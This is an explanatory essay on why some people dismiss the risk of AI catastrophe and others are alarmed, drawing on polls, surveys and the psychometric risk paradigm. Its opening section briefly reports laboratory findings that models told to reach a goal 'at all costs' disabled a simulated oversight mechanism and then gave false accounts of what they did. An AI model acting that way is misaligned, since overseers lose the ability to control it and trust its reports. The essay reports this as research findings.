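# Why Some People Dismiss the Risk of AI Catastrophe and Others Are Alarmed

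## What dismissal and alarm consist of

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction, mass death or permanent loss of human control. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI systems, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research did much to make those systems possible. Many people took the warning seriously, but many others, including some eminent computer scientists, called it hype, science fiction or a distraction from harms already under way.

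People who talk about AI catastrophe mostly have in mind either deliberate misuse or loss of control. In misuse, someone who wants to kill on a large scale gets help from an AI system, for example in making a pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control means that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition both systems that actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals and people who passively cede control, handing over decision after decision until they can no longer take them back.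 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans fear misuse much more than they fear the machines themselves.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so experts who estimate the probability of one are extrapolating. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system able to deceive its overseers or survive a shutdown, a propensity to use those abilities against people's intentions, and a setting with enough access and permissions for the result to matter. Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then given false accounts of what they did. As of February 2026, the evidence could not settle whether such behaviour would become dangerous in more capable systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from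 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which appeared in October, concludes that the published experiments still give only weak support to loss-of-control scenarios, and attributes this to immature testing methods rather than low risk. Sceptics and worried readers can both cite the review accurately, with sceptics stressing the weak evidence and worried readers the weak tests.

People's judgements of the risk depend partly on their general idea of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own and easy to switch off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who held the tool view knew less about AI safety research, while the most concerned were slightly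 less familiar with machine-learning engineering. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each view is. Other sceptics accept that a dangerous AI could exist but doubt that it would take people by surprise. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that any path to extinction would pass visible checkpoints, which would warn people that the hypothetical risk had become pressing.

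Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. Experts' estimates also depend on how they assume governments and companies will respond. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less, while a minority gave much higher figures that raised the mean. Because experts differ this much, a dismissive or alarmed answer from a member of the public does not by itself show that the person has reasoned badly.

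### Five judgements inside one opinion

Dismissal is judging the risk of AI catastrophe to be unreal, negligible, far off or not worth acting on now. Alarm is judging catastrophe to be likely or near enough to need action now. Conversation and polling run together several questions here that a person can answer separately:

1. Possibility: could AI cause a catastrophe at all?
2. Probability: how likely is it?
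3. Timing: how soon could it come?
4. Worry: how much does the thought trouble the person?
5. Priority: does it deserve effort now, given everything else that does?

A person can dismiss the risk because of a single negative answer about its possibility, probability, timing or priority, whereas someone who wants action now has usually answered yes to several of these questions. Neither definition includes worry, because a person can believe in a danger without feeling much about it.

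A 52-year-old pharmacist might be certain that AI could end humanity, and put the chance at 15%, but not expect it to happen before her grandchildren are old. It doesn't keep her awake, and she would rather the government dealt with drug prices. A pollster who asks only for a probability will count her as alarmed, since 15% is an enormous chance of everyone dying. But if the question is whether the danger should be a global priority alongside nuclear war, she may well answer "somewhat disagree" and be counted as dismissive. Her answers are consistent, because she thinks the risk is substantial but is one for a later generation, which will know more about it, to deal with.

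Real respondents resemble her. In The Argument's poll of US voters, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), these voters called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their two most important issues. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap for extinction from any cause. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. Answers also depended heavily on whether the question compared extinction with other issues. In one sample, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, but when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and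 law and order. The samples were small, and most of the data date from 2022 and 2023.

People can also want a risk prioritized without thinking it probable. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or more. So at least a third of the audience wanted priority for something they thought would probably not happen, which is how most people treat house fires. The audience had chosen to attend the talk, so these percentages can't be generalized to other groups.

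How worried people are about AI can also differ from what they believe will happen. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys American opinion on AI, objects to treating polls about how worried people are about a threat from AI as evidence of what they think will happen. A 2023 YouGov poll measured the two separately. It asked how likely AI was to end the human race, then asked only those who had not answered "impossible" how concerned they were.

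### The reasons people give for dismissal

The best evidence on why members of the public reject the warning comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). In 2023 the organisation asked 1,101 American adults from the online panel Prolific whether they agreed with the statement, and had them explain why in their own words. Two researchers read the answers of the 342 people who disagreed and marked every theme each answer explicitly mentioned, so one answer could have several. The right-hand column below, which is not from Rethink Priorities, matches each theme to the judgement it mainly bears on.

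| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical content | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more | Priority |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm | Possibility or probability |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is no threat now | Timing |
| Under control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it or turn it off | Possibility |
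| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do more good than harm | Priority |
| Not capable | 5% | AI has no feelings, consciousness or real intelligence | Possibility |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films | Possibility |

These percentages are shares of the 31.2% of respondents who disagreed with the statement. One commenter on the study misread the 23.4% as meaning that only 23% of people doubt that AI could cause extinction, and Moss corrected this. The 36% who named other priorities are about one in nine of all 1,101 respondents, and about ten people mentioned science fiction. The sample was not weighted to match the population.

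The statement itself probably invited the most common objection by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Someone who rejects that ranking may still want strict rules for AI. Respondents also often mentioned climate change, which the statement left out. Those below the median age named other priorities more often than older respondents did (43.3% versus 27.8%), but Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis and wants a larger study to confirm it.

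Moss was struck by how little people felt they had to add to their "not yet" answers. Many respondents wrote that AI could not cause extinction at present and stopped there, as if this settled whether to worry now. It settles that only if one also assumes, for instance, that AI will not become dangerous soon, or that people will have time to react when it does. The respondents may well have held such assumptions without writing them down. They were also judging the technology of 2023. One cited Siri's failure to take dictation, and another said that AI was only rewriting information it had collected. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could report that AI systems were performing at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Such progress can weaken an objection based on what AI cannot do, but it does not bear in the same way on the objection that "climate change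 matters more."

Later studies that code the public's objections in the same way are hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a survey of experts by Field. In it, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defines as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) was too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and 35% that "we can always just turn off" AI that behaves badly. These figures are well above most of those in the table, partly because it is easier to agree with a written statement than to think of the objection unprompted. But 77% of the same experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some of those who said artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about must also have agreed with this.

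### The reasons people give for seeing high risk

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, covers the alarmed side. In its survey, 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked those people to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% cited its effect on accurate information, 17% cited people's ability to control AI, and 11% cited criminal or other malicious use.

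Only the last two reasons relate to catastrophe, and only loosely. The man in his sixties whom Pew Research Center quotes on control feared that regulation would be too slow for the technology, which is a complaint about governments, and crime with faked voices is far from mass death. A person can therefore rate the risk of AI as very high without having any view about extinction, so the 57% who rated the risk high are not a measure of alarm. Control was the main reason for 17% of that group, or about one American adult in ten. People who rated the risk low made up 6% of the sample, too few for Pew to analyse, so the survey cannot be used to update the objections from 2023.

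AI researchers answer much as the public does. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% named malicious use, 8.8% misinformation, 5.1% hype and 3.4% existential risk. A further 4% named alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and the results do show that few of these researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still worry more about misinformation because it is already here, and the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that such researchers are common.

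### Which parts of the judgement need explaining

The two groups give different kinds of reasons. People who reject the extinction warning mostly say that other problems rank higher or that the danger is far off, and few of them argue that an AI takeover is impossible. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, only 13% gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. People who see high risk talk mostly about harms they can already picture in a classroom or a news feed. The main thing to explain is therefore why people who grant catastrophe some chance rank it so low and discount it so heavily for being far off, more than why anyone believes or disbelieves in it.

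Control is the only subject that appears in both lists. Some people who dismiss the risk are sure that humans will keep control of AI because humans program it, while some who see high risk are sure that humans will lose control. They seem to disagree about what sort of thing AI is and how competent its overseers are. People also cite AI's benefits as a reason to discount the danger, which is puzzling because a technology's usefulness does not logically make it safe.

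None of this shows that the reasons on either list caused the opinions. Rethink Priorities warns that people may be making sense of a reaction after the fact, and that they might go on objecting even after someone answers their objection. Coleman and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to consider a threat to a city of a million people before considering the extinction of everyone. This lowered the median probability that people required before extinction should become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. If people set priorities by comparing a danger's probability with a threshold, some should then have moved extinction up the list, but they ranked it against healthcare, education and the rest just as the other half did. In another experiment, ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value (multiplying the size of a harm by its probability) also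 left priorities unchanged, and the trained group gave extinction a lower probability, 5% against 12%. Coleman and colleagues suspect that such priorities are fairly fixed, but allow that people may instead care more about relieving suffering now than about safeguarding the future, a preference that reasoning about probabilities would not change.

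## How question wording changes the share who seem alarmed

National polls can sort people as inconsistently as the two questions sorted the 52-year-old pharmacist. Between October 2025 and September 2026, American pollsters reported that anywhere from 27% (The Argument, an online magazine) to 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll) of people expect, fear or see some danger that AI will end humanity. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the results of a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the method and main results of a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the network's own poll. YouGov (2026) also asked its own panel about AI and extinction in spring 2026, a few weeks after a separate YouGov survey about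 technology in general.

| Poll | Date | US sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
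| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | Most worry |
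| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The CBS News result is only loosely comparable to the others, because harm to people can fall far short of extinction. Someone who worries that an AI agent will empty pensioners' bank accounts would count toward that majority.

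Even the two polls about likelihood differ by 26 points. The Argument polled registered voters, while Yahoo polled all adults seven months earlier. The wording also differs, and a person can say that AI will "destroy humanity" without predicting anyone's death. People could easily use those words to express the most common complaint that Pew Research Center recorded, that AI weakens human abilities and connections. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributes without an experiment that changes one at a time.

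### Likelihood, risk and concern

Public First asked people to rate the risk from AI, and the share who seem alarmed depends on which answers one counts. Seventeen per cent called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) likewise reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% gave no answer. The total is 78% if one counts everyone who saw some risk, but 37% if one counts only "significant" and above.

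The words on the scale don't stand for fixed probabilities either. Most people would call a 1% chance of rain small, but they wouldn't board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and a respondent could reasonably call a 1% chance of extinction moderate. "Almost certain" is also unclear when it describes something AI "could" do. Some of the 17% may be nearly sure that AI will destroy humanity, while others may be nearly sure only that it is possible.

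Journalists then reported these ratings as feelings. Landymore's title uses "terrified" and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses "fear", though a person can calmly rate a risk as moderate. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* similarly overstates the result of the Yahoo survey, in which the majority included everyone who answered "somewhat likely".

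YouGov asks people how concerned they are, "if at all", by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents could take this to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. They might also mix the three. Suppose one woman puts the chance at 1% and answers "very concerned", as a parent might about the possibility of a child drowning. Her brother puts it at 30% but never thinks about it and answers "not very concerned". The question would rank her as the more alarmed of the two, even though he thinks the outcome is far more likely.

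Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings in April 2023 by asking separate questions about everyday worry and likelihood. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. That question covered every negative effect, including job losses, so worry about extinction alone can hardly have been more common. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI. Most of them probably held this opinion when a pollster raised the subject but seldom thought about it otherwise.

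Asking whether a catastrophe is "likely" can produce a very different total from asking whether people are "concerned" about it. In a second YouGov poll that April, 62% said that an act of God was likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned that it would. The totals for AI in the same poll were nearly equal, at 44% for "likely" and 46% for "concerned", but the gap for an act of God makes that agreement look like a coincidence.

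In the two surveys, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 41% were concerned that "a technology" would. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second. The gap could be chance, since the samples have margins of error of about three and four points. The technology survey also dealt largely with everyday things such as smartphones and social media, so respondents may have been thinking of those. But YouGov had found a much larger gap in the same direction in April 2023. When asked about the end of the human race before any cause was mentioned, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it.

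YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, so polls that name AI are likely to show more concern than polls in which people have to bring it up themselves.

### Time limits, rival threats and "not sure"

None of the questions behind the headline results in the table set a time limit, so a respondent who thinks machines may replace humans in the year 3000 can truthfully answer "likely", and so can one who expects it by 2035. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's figure from the same month was 44%, on a question with no time limit. The longer time limit explains the rise from 9% to 22%, but the two polls also used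 different answer scales, which may account for part of the gap between 22% and 44%. These 2023 figures don't show how people would now answer about the next ten years.

Listing AI with other threats can also reduce the share of people who seem alarmed about it, but mainly when they have to choose one threat. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov had respondents rate nine possible causes of extinction one by one. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but 46% were concerned about it, the same share as when YouGov asked about AI alone. When Rethink Priorities had people pick the single most likely cause, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. In the YouGov poll, one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including alien invasion. These people made up about a fifth of those concerned about AI, and their answers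 show a general readiness to say "concerned" more than any view about AI.

A question that makes people choose between dangers can also understate how many worry about each one. Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% named humans using AI to do harm to humanity, while 33% named autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Respondents who worried about both had to pick one, so the 33% leaves out some people who fear autonomous AI. CBS News found in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

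Pollsters also differ in how they treat undecided people. YouGov offers "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it in spring 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only about 2% gave no answer on human survival, possibly because Quinnipiac doesn't offer an option like "not sure". In the question sheet it published in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), the question on losing one's job to AI has four levels of concern, and "don't know" appears only as a column for recording answers. People without a view have to say so unprompted or choose a level of concern.

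Removing the undecided from both polls raises YouGov's 45% to about 54% and Quinnipiac's 73% to about 74%, which closes less than a third of the gap. Some of the rest must come from the wording of the questions, since it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Some may be a real change in opinion. SmarterArticles recounts that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Public First began its interviews five days later, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Argument's 27% and YouGov's 45% predate those warnings.

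### YouGov's question since 2023

The best way to see whether opinion has changed is to repeat a question in the same words. Surveys on AI rarely do this. Our World in Data notes that most of them measure opinion at a single point in time, and *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the research. YouGov's question on the end of the human race is an exception, and its results now cover three years.

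YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. Critics objected that the poll had first quoted an open letter about AI's "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened people into agreement. A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the quotation, let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, and added rival threats. The result was again 46%. This suggests the quotation had little effect, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out.

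YouGov (2023) recorded a figure of 43% by November. A year later it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which summarizes a YouGov survey from late November and early December 2024. YouGov (2025) then reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and the figure reached 45% in spring 2026. With samples of about 1,100 people, two readings must differ by five or six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% were both large enough, but the difference between April 2023 and spring 2026 was not, so overall concern was about the same after three years of rapid progress in AI.

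Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the share who were "not at all concerned" fell from 23% to 16%, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. The total share who were concerned rose by only two points. YouGov interviewed different people each time, so the figures describe the population and can't show how any one person's view changed.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, almost unchanged. Unless moderates became much less concerned, overall concern must have risen since 2023.

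### One public, two headlines

Suppose two pollsters visit the same town of 100 adults, and nobody changes their mind between the visits. One asks whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct and accepts "not sure" as an answer. The other asks how concerned people are that AI could threaten human survival and offers only degrees of concern. The numbers below are invented, except for the two totals.

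| People | What they think | Answer on likelihood | Answer on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Extinction from AI is more likely than not, sooner or later | Likely | Concerned |
| 24 | The chance is about one in ten, which is troubling | Not likely | Concerned |
| 12 | The chance is about one in a hundred, but everyone would die | Not likely | Concerned |
| 12 | They have never thought about it | Not sure | 10 concerned, 2 decline to answer |
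| 25 | The chance is nil or close to it | Not likely | Not concerned |

The first pollster reports that 27% of the town think AI is likely to wipe out humanity. The second reports that 73% are concerned about AI's threat to human survival. That figure includes ten people who had no opinion and chose "somewhat concerned" because it sounded sensible. Both reports are accurate. If nine of the 27 people who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity expect this to happen within ten years, a third pollster who asks about that period could report 9%.

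None of the three figures shows how many people are alarmed, because none of the pollsters asked whether anyone should act now. Some of the 27 may expect extinction in five hundred years and want nothing done about it, and many of the 24 who put the chance at one in ten may want action this year. To count the alarmed, a pollster would have to ask the same people about probability, timing and priority, and look at how their answers combine. The Argument came closest, by asking the same voters about likelihood and their most important issues.

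The town example also omits many differences between the real polls behind the two figures. The Argument polled voters in early summer, while Quinnipiac polled adults in September, amid many warnings about AI.

### Opinions that people form while answering

Many respondents have probably never considered whether AI could end humanity until a pollster asks. Survey researchers call an answer a pseudo-opinion when someone gives it because they were asked, without having a settled view. Rethink Priorities saw this as a real risk in its own 2023 poll, and was running a qualitative project to find out how people think about such questions.

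When views are this unsettled, a short description of AI can change survey answers a lot. In early 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and got 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Its poll also offered fewer answers and had a smaller sample, so the description can't explain all of the 39-point gap.

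Some wording changes matter very little, however. When YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about pausing AI development, with arguments for the pause, arguments on both sides or no arguments, support stayed between 57% and 61%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any comparison between two pollsters. The result suggests that adding a sentence of argument affects people's answers less than changing what they are asked to judge or which answers they can choose.

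Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, both above the 9% of respondents who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have kept quiet about holding the belief, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were. Rethink Priorities could not distinguish between these explanations.

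Polls are still useful when these problems affect every answer in the same way. YouGov's wording may inflate concern, but if it does so equally each year, the rise from 36% to 45% still reflects growing concern. Groups who answer the same question can also be compared, provided they understand it the same way. Reading a single percentage as the share of Americans who hold a belief is much riskier, and inferring how firmly they hold it is riskier still. Even if the total stays steady, thousands of people could be changing their answers in both directions, which only repeat interviews with the same people would reveal.

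Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something is different from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Most survey questions on AI measure what people think. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expects views on AI to harden only once people see its effects in their own lives. He compares the situation with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Jain recalls that before the Supreme Court overturned it, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how badly the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022.

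## Dread, novelty and control: the psychometric paradigm

Pollsters who ask about AI alone, or alongside a few other threats, can count the people who are concerned but learn little about which features of a hazard concern them. In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon began asking the same people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, then looked for what the frightening ones had in common. This method is called the psychometric paradigm. It grew out of a debate over how much risk a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed inferring the answer from economic data, assuming that society had already found roughly the right balance by trial and error. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough*.

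### From nine scales to two dimensions

Their participants were 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, who judged 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online. The repeat used the same 30 hazards and almost all the same wording, and the paper gives the average rating of every hazard on every scale, so a reader can follow the whole method.

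Some of the participants ranked the hazards by the risk of dying from them. They then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that something twice as risky got 20. In 2013, handguns scored highest, at 77, and nuclear power second, at 64. Cars scored 50 and X-rays 20.

All the participants then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Six were whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether a person can escape harm through skill or care, and how new the risk is. The other three were whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it on a gut level, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. The researchers averaged the answers across people, so each hazard ended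 up with nine numbers that didn't show how any individual had rated it.

Nine numbers per hazard are hard to take in, and they overlap. Hazards that kill many people at once also tend to be dreaded and to leave people little chance of protecting themselves, so those three scales largely repeat one another. Factor analysis finds a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that summarise many overlapping scales. With two factors, a hazard's average on any scale (standardised to make the scales comparable) is roughly *a* × D + *b* × U, where D and U are the hazard's scores on the two factors. Each scale has its own loadings, *a* and *b*, which measure how closely it follows each factor, from 0 for no relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect positive or negative correlation.

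Squaring a loading gives the share of a scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In 2013 the loadings on one factor were 0.90 for dread, 0.88 for lack of control, 0.85 for killing many at once, 0.67 for fatality and 0.65 for involuntariness, and small for the other four scales. The nine squares add up to about 3.3 out of a possible 9, or 37% of the total variation. The other factor, which mostly combined delayed harm, newness, and ignorance among scientists and the people exposed, accounted for 47%. Two scores per hazard therefore captured 84% of the variation in the original nine scales. In 1978 the two factors accounted for 59% and 21%.

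Researchers have to decide what the factors mean from the loadings a computer produces. Fischhoff and colleagues first called their factors "technological risk" and "severity", and in their data involuntariness and lack of control loaded on the first. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the *Science* article that made the method famous, used the names that have lasted, "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, and high on unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

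### Nuclear power, X-rays and cars

The table gives the 2013 averages for three hazards. The original scales for control and newness ran the other way, so their values are reversed here to make a higher number always mean more dread or less familiarity. The two rows of averages are simple means, which are easier to follow than factor scores but cruder.

| Scale (7 = most) | Cars | X-rays | Nuclear power |
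|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Uncontrollable | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Kills many at once | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Fatal | 4.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| **Average, dread risk** | **3.6** | **3.2** | **5.6** |
| Delayed | 2.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Unknown to science | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| New | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| **Average, unknown risk** | **2.2** | **3.8** | **3.7** |

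Nuclear power scores highest on every dread scale. X-rays are about as unfamiliar but much less dreadful, and cars are familiar and only moderately dreadful, though they kill far more people than nuclear power does. Slovic's group had found much the same in a survey of some 90 hazards. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 account, reports that people saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable, and microwave ovens as poorly understood but unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

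A hazard's position can shift over the decades. In 1978 nuclear power was extreme on both dimensions, but by 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, while people still rated it as catastrophic. Both samples were too small to measure such shifts precisely, but the change suggests that people can get used to a technology without coming to see it as harmless.

Slovic's 1987 article also compared the public with experts. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The League ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them seventh. Both groups ranked cars first or second. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings reflected other things too. Slovic and his colleagues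 could predict those ratings almost perfectly from how dreadful and lethal a hazard seemed and how many deaths people expected from it, including in a disastrous year. In effect, the experts considered only an average year, while the public also considered the worst one.

An AI catastrophe would come last on any list of risks ranked by past deaths. Experts could instead estimate expected deaths. A 1% chance that everyone dies within 75 years means about a million expected deaths a year, close to the number killed on the world's roads. A 0.001% chance means about a thousand. Mortality records can't show which probability is closer to the truth, so the experts' method, which worked well for cars and X-rays, gives no firm answer here.

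### Where AI falls

The study closest to a classic rating of AI is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, by Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025). In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on nine scales. Eight scales matched the originals. For the ninth, they asked whether few or many people were exposed, instead of whether the hazard killed many people at once.

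Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven, with an average unknown-risk score of 4.5. The next highest, for sharing personal information on social media, was 3.6. Generative AI scored 4.4 on dread, behind malware and the theft of identities and passwords. Yet the workers rated its overall risk at only 3.9 out of 7, the lowest score except for ordinary internet browsing. Those who found generative AI more dreadful tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it more unfamiliar did not (−0.05).

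The workers had just read a definition of generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT among the examples. They were rating something that many of them probably used at work, so their answers can't be taken as judgments about the risk of human extinction.

Other recent research covers more kinds of AI but omits the classic scales. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 1,100 Germans 71 short statements about AI's future, including that AI considers humans a threat. Participants rated the statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, but not for control, dread or newness. According to *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), research on how people see the risks of AI built for specific tasks focuses mostly on health, consumer behaviour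 and finance. Nobody appears to have published ratings of AI catastrophe on the dread and unknown scales.

The ratings below are therefore invented, to show where it might fall.

| Scale (7 = most) | Invented rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 7 | It would harm people who had never used AI |
| Uncontrollable | 6 | Hardly anyone could escape through personal skill or care |
| Kills many at once | 7 | True by definition of most versions |
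| Dreaded | 5 | Horrible to imagine, though many people discuss it calmly |
| Fatal | 6 | Extinction is fatal, but a permanent loss of control need not be |
| Delayed | 4 | It could follow a system's release by days or by decades |
| Unknown to those exposed | 6 | Few people can picture how it would happen |
| Unknown to science | 5 | Experts give widely different probabilities |
| New | 7 | No earlier technology posed it |

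The averages are 6.2 for dread and 5.5 for unknown risk, which would put AI catastrophe above nuclear power on both. Changing a few of the ratings by a point or two would not move it close to cars or X-rays.

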